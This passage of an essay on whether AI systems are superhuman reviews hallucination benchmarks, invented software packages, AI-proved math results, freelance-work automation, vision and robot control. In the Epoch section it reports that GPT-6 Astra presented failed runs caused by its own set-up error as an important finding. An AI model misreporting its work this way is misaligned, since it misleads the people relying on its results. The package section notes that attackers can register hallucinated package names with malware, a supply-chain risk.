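The hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining or being partly right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

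At the test's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would get by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 still answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model, and had a net score of 46. The gap between these figures means it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 32% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 22/32, or roughly 70%. Of the answers it gave, 22% to 24% were wrong, depending on how many of the remaining questions it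 answered partly correctly.

Fable 5.1 should be wrong less often in ordinary use, where questions are easier and it can search the web. But the test shows that even a model instructed to abstain when unsure may still guess most of the time.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of just 4%. Its net score was below the third-highest, 46, so its accuracy was at most about 49%, at least 19 points below Fable 5.1's. Some of the gap may come from Argon declining questions it could have answered correctly, and some from it having less knowledge. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. Carbon's accuracy was about 9 points lower than Fable 5.1's, but it gave about a fifth as many wrong answers.

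A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

Whether caution is worth its cost depends on how bad a mistake is. On the original version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Argon was therefore wrong on about 7.5% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. Their net scores were almost equal, but other penalties would separate them widely:

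| Points off for each mistake | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 (the published net score) | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | 28 | 6 |
| 9 | −18 | −107 |

The last two rows are calculated from the rounded figures, on the assumption that the models' behaviour wouldn't change. A model told about a nine-point penalty might abstain more often. If these two didn't, both would do worse than a model that refused every question.

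Google's progress is good evidence that hallucination rates are not fixed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test's launch, with a net score of 13. Its accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, so it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly. Argon cut that share to 7.5%, with accuracy only 4 points lower. Much of the earlier model's hallucination apparently came from answering when it should have abstained, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Models from other companies also became more knowledgeable. The best accuracy on the original test rose from 39% at launch to 57% with GPT-5.5 in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, and then to 63% with Astra.

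### Invented software and invented concepts

Progress has been slower on hallucinated software packages. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name from public registries, and much software relies on them. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name, and anyone who then follows the model's advice will install it.

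Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. The share of mentions that were of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between, in ascending order. Spracklen and colleagues had used the same requests in an earlier study and found an average of 5.2% for the commercial models of 2024 and 3.6% for the best of them, so commercial models had hardly improved. Open models had averaged 21.7% in 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, was at 4.8%.

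All five models had 104 invented names in common, so checking with a second model won't always expose the mistake. The danger has so far been limited. Outsiders registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, though they registered at least one of them with malware.

None of the five models was among the best of late 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. The models also worked without search, although a harness could check a name against a registry almost instantly. People make mistakes on this task too. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some real packages and correct lines of code as hallucinations, and fixing this lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

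*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested whether models recognise things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen combined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any model that described one of these as real was hallucinating.

The wording of the question greatly affected how often models hallucinated. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether an invented term existed, it wrongly treated the term as real 6% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, it did so 42% of the time. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 3% and 33%, so newer versions weren't reliably better, and neither were larger models. On questions about meaning, a Llama model with 70 billion weights hallucinated 51% of the time, compared with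 26% for one with 8 billion. Some of the small models that did best were also more likely to abstain on real, common concepts.

Even when models abstained, their replies sometimes contained falsehoods. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false information about related things in 11 of them. One model correctly doubted that a "Delta Air train crash" had happened, then described a different accident that it had apparently made up.

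Most of the 23 models in the study were small open ones, and the only proprietary models were four versions of Gemini, so the results don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots abstain. Some of the invented terms are reasonable phrases. Levamisole is a drug, and a doctor who heard of "levamisole dermatitis" might well explain it as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The benchmark would count that explanation as a hallucination if a model gave it without any sign of doubt. Data on how often doctors do the same would be useful.

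### Does reliability mean making no mistakes?

A superhuman system has to make fewer mistakes than the best people, but it doesn't have to be perfect, just as no one expects the best surgeon in the world never to make a mistake. Some hallucination therefore doesn't rule out superhuman performance across all tasks. Showing that a system meets this standard would require comparing its error rate with those of the best people on the same tasks.

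Good comparisons between models and people are scarce. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields who could use the web. But a multiple-choice exam rewards everyone for guessing, so these scores don't show how many of the experts would have admitted that they were unsure.

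AA-Omniscience allows abstention, but Artificial Analysis lists no human score for it. One person would presumably know very few of the answers across 42 specialist topics and would say so. Someone who answered 3% of the questions correctly and abstained from the rest would have a net score of 3 and a hallucination rate of zero. Fable 5.1 would have a much higher net score than that person, but also a much higher hallucination rate. To judge whether the model is superhuman, we should compare it with a specialist in each topic, who would know much more than 3% of the answers and might also sometimes be confidently wrong. Without scores for such specialists, we can't say whether 22% wrong answers is worse than the best people would do, though that error rate would clearly be unacceptable in a pharmacist.

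The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A lawyer who can't remember a precedent will rarely invent one, and a court may treat an invented case as worse than a missing one. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing even one material hallucination. This rule is demanding for long documents because small error rates add up, as they do over long coding tasks. If 99.9% of a system's statements are true and its mistakes are independent, a document with 200 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

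Tools can prevent many of these mistakes. A system can look up every case it cites and every package it recommends, as a careful person would, but faster and without getting bored. Tasks such as judging whether a patient will respond to a treatment are harder, because no source contains the answer. To do them well, a system's confidence has to match how likely it is to be right. People are often bad at this. The experienced programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down.

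No single confidence threshold suits every task. A system suggesting plots for a novel should guess freely, but one answering a question about a drug interaction should abstain unless it is nearly certain. If a model had to be equally cautious on every task, it would do worse on one kind in order to do well on the other, and superhuman performance across all tasks would be out of reach. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating the threshold in the instructions removes this trade-off, because a single model can then be best at every level of caution. They leave open whether existing models can adjust their behaviour this way.

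## Problems that no human had solved

In 2026, foundation models solved many problems that no human had solved, including some of the most famous in mathematics. They couldn't have looked up or memorised the answers, and a vote among the people who wrote their training data wouldn't have produced them. Foundation models can therefore do more than repeat or average what people already know.

Mathematicians solve an open problem whenever they publish a new theorem, so solving one doesn't by itself make a system superhuman. An "open" problem may also have an answer that few people have noticed. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but people had solved some of them years earlier. Problems that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades are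 better evidence, since somebody would almost certainly have known of an answer if one existed.

### Two counterexamples and two proofs

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2*n* pairs. More cleverly chosen grids give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs stays below any fixed power of *n* greater than 1, such as n^1.01, once *n* is large enough.

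An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, so for some fixed power above 1, some arrangements have more pairs than that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company was evaluating the model when it produced the disproof. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument. Others have since built on it, including one group that showed that a well-known conjecture about sums and products is false for real numbers.

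The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point in space to a new position. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x, y + x²) keeps areas the same, and the rule (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial rule changes areas or volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the factor and finding two points that the rule moves to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

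The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on the line with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 10¹².

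Claude's failure to prove the hypothesis in August was a poor guide to what a model could help prove three months later. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that failure, along with Claude's progress on a related problem. In October an OpenAI model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the same example to roughly 10²¹. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he and Claude had developed over about six weeks.

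Alpöge didn't release an ordinary paper. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement is right. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
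2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to write a shorter version, which they released on 25 November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that this cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter version proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour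 run.

The fourth problem, VP ≠ VNP, is whether some calculations have no shortcut. The determinant of a square grid of numbers combines products of its entries, adding some and subtracting others. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad − bc. The permanent uses the same products but adds them all, giving ad + bc. A 30-by-30 grid has about 2.7 × 10³² such products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in tens of thousands of steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

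On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the conjecture, both written by AI and checked in Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Human experts had checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed. In Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP, the match between the formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, nevertheless called it the field's most important result of the year so far.

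These cases differ in how much people contributed. A strong number theorist and Claude produced the Riemann proof together, so we can't infer from it whether Claude would have succeeded alone. OpenAI's October 2026 release is better evidence about models working by themselves. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

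### How often the models fail

Companies can announce their successes without disclosing their failures. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, at a total cost of about $2,000 in tokens, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI did disclose that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release were about 9% of those attempted.

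*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. At the time, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

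Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computation. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the cost about 11 times higher, or between $1,000 and $11,000 per result. That is still less than a mathematician earns in a few months.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can go beyond what people knew, so a high failure rate doesn't weaken the case against a human ceiling. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the unit distance result an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. The failure rate does matter for whether a model can be relied on to solve a new problem. A model that solves 6% of hard open problems is not reliable, though no mathematician has come close to solving 234 of them across most areas of the subject.

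Researchers can get around selective announcements by choosing a list of problems without regard to which ones AI has solved. Early results were mixed. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven out of ten research-level problems basically right on a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved three of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list of open problems, and that those three were among the less interesting ones.

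*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published in December, provides the most informative count so far. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at the top 100. Of these, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The list doesn't depend on company announcements, so it also counts the problems that AI failed to solve.

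On problems that no human had solved, AI is compared with the entire profession, a much higher standard than the typical expert or even the best individual. However, djbinder explains that AI solved some of the recent problems by itself and people solved others with heavy use of AI, so this isn't a comparison of AI with people working separately. Companies also had a strong incentive to use their computing power on famous problems. Obscure problems might be solved more slowly because nobody tries a model on them, or faster because fewer people have attempted them.

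#### Are the models just good at finding counterexamples?

A sceptic might accept all this but suspect that the models are only good at finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general conjecture, and a computer can search through far more cases than a person can. Proving a conjecture, however, requires an argument that covers every case.

The data doesn't support this suspicion. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372, or 21%. If Tao is right about the Jacobian counterexample, some counterexamples also take more than a fast search.

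### New answers from known methods

The new results show that language models can do more than repeat or rearrange known solutions, because these problems had none. The models may still only be recombining what they have read, as many people hold, since a new proof can consist largely of known methods.

In OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick he sometimes uses, which is to replace a smooth shape called a manifold with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. In Proofs and Prompts' collection *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the trick turned up in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls these solutions "deeply creative".

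OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is similar. Leech and colleagues describe its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the ingredients were available to any expert, but despite their efforts, no expert had combined them this way.

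People also do a lot of mathematics by recombining known methods. Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If combining known methods in new ways is enough to solve problems no one had solved, then a model that can only recombine methods can still exceed human ability. It is harder to say whether the models have also invented methods as original as the best human ones, because mathematicians have had only weeks to study most of these proofs, and a new idea could easily go unnoticed in 76,000 lines of code.

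Zhang and colleagues showed that an imitator can outperform its sources, mainly by lowering the temperature to remove scattered mistakes. That doesn't help when nobody has the right answer, so it also can't explain the proofs. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which only a language model could answer a question reliably. Models have since been the first to answer many questions, but they don't yet do so reliably.

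The results therefore support claim 3, that models can surpass people with later training and tools, much more than claim 1, that pretraining alone is enough. Although the companies used general models rather than systems built only for mathematics, we can't infer that the same models would be as far ahead of people at tasks that no program like Lean can check.

### When the check is an experiment

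In most sciences, someone has to test an answer in the world because a computer can't confirm that it's right. Protein design is an example. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked its general-purpose models to design new proteins that would bind, or stick, to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a molecule in the body and blocking it. Biologists usually design binding proteins with specialised AI models, but GPT-6.2 worked by reasoning and writing code.

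Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs succeeded, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*. That rate can be useful because, if each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. In practice, the chance would vary because some targets are much harder than others.

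The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 is better than specialised methods, let alone superhuman. A fair comparison would have both design proteins for the same targets, since an 11% success rate could be excellent for one target and poor for another. OpenAI also used specialised models to help supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the rate is for the combined system. A protein that binds its target in a laboratory may still fail as a drug because it is toxic or breaks down in the blood, and finding out takes years of further tests.

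Wrong answers also take more work to rule out in biology. Lean can find one true proof among a hundred false ones with some computing time, but someone has to make and test each protein a model designs. This slows research and limits how much a model can learn from its own attempts.

Some theories are even harder to test. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. VentureBeat reports that physicists are contesting it. A proof checker could show that the equations follow from the assumptions, but not that they describe nature, and no current experiment can directly test gravity at the scales where such a theory matters most. Even if the theory is right, it may be decades before anyone can count it as a superhuman result.

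### Who chooses the questions

People posed all four problems described above, and the problems were well known to be difficult and important before any model tried them. Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work is left once AI can solve such problems.

Some mathematicians see the change as fundamental. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of OpenAI's result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction", and he expects a massive transformation in mathematics. Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI's list included almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. Sauer warns colleagues that if they retreat to whatever they currently regard as the human part of mathematics, their role will keep shrinking.

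Nicholas Williams stresses what the models haven't done. He argues that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and that the goal must always be human understanding. Henry Wilton regards open problems as a resource that the community built up over decades or centuries to give its work direction. He accuses OpenAI of damaging that community for financial gain and complains that it didn't explain how it selected the problems. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, stating, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

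Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, rejects that complaint, comparing it to asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

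Mathematicians' understanding is lagging behind proof. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, that explains the argument for the zeta function. The draft reduced the central inequality to thirteen statements but didn't prove them, so it still relied on the Lean code for that inequality. This doesn't make the theorem less true, but a mathematician who wants to use the method elsewhere needs to know why it works.

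People can judge an explanation of a proof within weeks by reading it, but judging a choice of questions takes much longer. Erdős's question about unit distances turned out to be valuable over 80 years, partly because of the mathematics people developed in failed attempts to answer it. Chandra and colleagues had the impression that current agents tend to suggest uninteresting problems in physics. To show that a model chooses better questions than the best mathematicians, someone would have to collect conjectures from both and wait to see which ones led to worthwhile mathematics. AI could shorten the wait by solving the problems faster, but people would still have to agree on which answers were valuable.

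## Paid work, perception and physical tasks

A model that helps prove a famous theorem may still be unable to design a ring or tie a rubbish bag. People spend far more time on practical work like this than on theorems, and a system that was superhuman across all human tasks would have to be better than people at all of it.

### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects from fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Each project includes instructions, any files the freelancer worked from, and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

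An agent gets the instructions and files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators say yes. The evaluators use the freelancer's work as a reference, so they apparently know which work is the agent's, and a bias for or against AI could affect the scores.

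Manus, the best agent at launch, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, based on evaluations by people working for Scale Labs, part of Scale AI. By November the best rate was 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

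| Date | Published by | Automation rates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues | Manus 2.5%, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both 2.1%; GPT-5, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 0.8% and 1.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Center for AI Safety | Claude Fable 5 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% |

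Anthropic doesn't state in its table who judged the work. Scale Labs probably did, since it runs the manual evaluations for the index. Whether the judges were people matters because AI judges are much too generous. When the Center for AI Safety tried one, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges can't reliably operate the software.

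Better harnesses probably account for some of the rise. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work and requested changes. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. But Fable 5.2's rate was more than twice Fable 5.1's. If Anthropic's figures for both come from the same harness, most of that gain must have come from the model.

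#### How the agents failed

In about 400 evaluations from 2025, 45.6% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had more than one problem. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and another drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Most successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

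By mid-2026, the problems were often less obvious. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still too crude for professional work.

Judging such work is harder than rejecting an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable judgment, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree 94.2% of the time by both rejecting nearly everything. The researchers checked every submission that counted as a success, so the early scores are probably not too high. But they expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and at an automation rate of 41%, disagreements could affect the result much more.

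The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a project would take a person increased. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons for software therefore don't apply to freelance work in general.

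#### What a perfect score would mean

An agent with a 100% automation rate would match one paid freelancer on every project, which is a much lower standard than beating the best designer or animator. A second freelancer wouldn't match the first every time either, so we would need to know how often the second succeeds to tell whether 41.3% is far below an ordinary professional.

The index also leaves out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring and project management. These exclusions probably raise AI's scores. But it also leaves out back-end programming, which models are good at, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser.

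### Why GDPval gives higher figures

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), was another test from October 2025. It covered tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The tasks came from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and experts judged whether they preferred a model's work or a person's. The best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index at the time completed 2.5% of the projects.

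The main reason is probably the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on work common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Models have plenty of text to learn these from. A freelance project might instead require a 3D model, several matching images and a set of measurements that all agree, and one bad file can make the whole project unacceptable.

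Disagreement between graders may also make models look closer to people than they are, because random errors push win rates towards 50%. According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, GDPval's human graders agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 70% of the time. If each grader had an 80% chance of picking the better piece, two graders would agree 68% of the time, and a model that did better work on 10% of tasks would appear to win 26% of them.

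An average preference can also hide rare but serious mistakes. According to the podcast's summary, a "catastrophic error", such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, caused 2.7% of AI's losses. An employer might reasonably refuse to use such a system even if its typical report was better than a person's.

Neither test covers meetings, negotiations or the other ways people coordinate their work. One of the podcast's hosts considers this coordination the core of many office jobs. A system could write every document in an office better than the staff and still be unable to get two departments to agree.

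### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who submitted such work would have had to revise it.

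The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding instead of a mistake in its set-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

The 65% slightly understates what models can do, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right. Epoch now partly automates that task. Newer models still fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

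*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar weakness in otherwise excellent work. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, with notes from Auden's scholarship, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was like a children's game. The model could fix each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it hadn't noticed any of them on its own.

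This is one user's impression, and Mollick admits that the instructions may have been at fault, but it agrees with Epoch's results. The remaining weakness in such work is often judging whether the result is good, which reinforcement learning can't easily teach without a reliable way to score the result.

### How well general models see

An agent has to see a ring, a floor plan or a video properly to judge it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work by looking or listening, especially in architecture and game development. Faulty perception also accounted for most of the mistakes on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected.

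*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), by Ramachandran and colleagues, compared general models with specialist systems on standard vision tasks. The tasks included naming what a picture shows, finding each object, tracing its outline, and estimating how far away each part of a scene is and which way its surfaces face. The general models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, and the paper also reports some results for o3.

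Most of these models could output only text, whereas a specialist system might output a distance for every point in a picture. The researchers therefore broke each task into a series of questions. To locate a dog, for example, a model could pick the part of the picture that contains it, then repeat this with smaller and smaller parts.

The general models weren't close to the best specialists on any task. They were better at recognising things than at judging shape and distance, perhaps because internet captions usually name what is in a picture but rarely give measurements. GPT-4o was the best non-reasoning model on four of the six tasks. Reasoning models such as o3 did better on shape and distance. Models that could produce pictures sometimes added objects that weren't there or shifted the scene.

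These results compare general models with specialist systems, not with people. No one can look at a photograph and give an exact distance for every point in it, so a general model could do much worse than a specialist system at this task and still be better than people. A general model with access to a specialist system could also use it as a tool and do about as well as that system.

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones perform considerably better on at least some visual tasks. On Chartography, a test of reading charts without tools, Anthropic reports 73.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%. But charts are flat and labeled, so these scores aren't evidence that models have become equally good at judging distance in a cluttered room, which robots constantly need to do.

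### How well foundation models control robots

Robots that run on foundation models can already do some household tasks, but they do most of them unreliably. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a family of these models, can control a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers.

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's own success rates for a humanoid called Apollo:

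| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking something up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

Most adults can do all of these almost every time. The robot's success rates on the two light-bulb tasks differ sharply. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads and stopping before forcing them, whereas unscrewing one requires less precision. The robot used one type of hand for picking things up and another for the finer tasks, so the rates depend on the hardware as well as the model.

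General-purpose language models can also control robots, and they are improving quickly. When Anthropic ran its own evaluation on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns an instruction such as "walk to the table" into movements. The language model needs time to think, but a robot that starts to fall has to react at once. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on using language models to operate robots, names this delay and poor reliability as the main limits, but suggests that both can probably be overcome.

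#### Why the internet teaches so little about touch

To learn to screw in a bulb from examples, a robot needs records of what its sensors detected at each moment and what its motors did next. A video on the internet shows a hand turning the bulb but not how hard the fingers press or when they feel resistance. Written instructions are even less helpful, since they usually say to turn the bulb until it is tight, which people have to judge by feel.

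Developers therefore collect this data themselves. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that a person remotely controls the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns to imitate the recordings. The designer chose tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter because they seemed to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras and more demonstrations.

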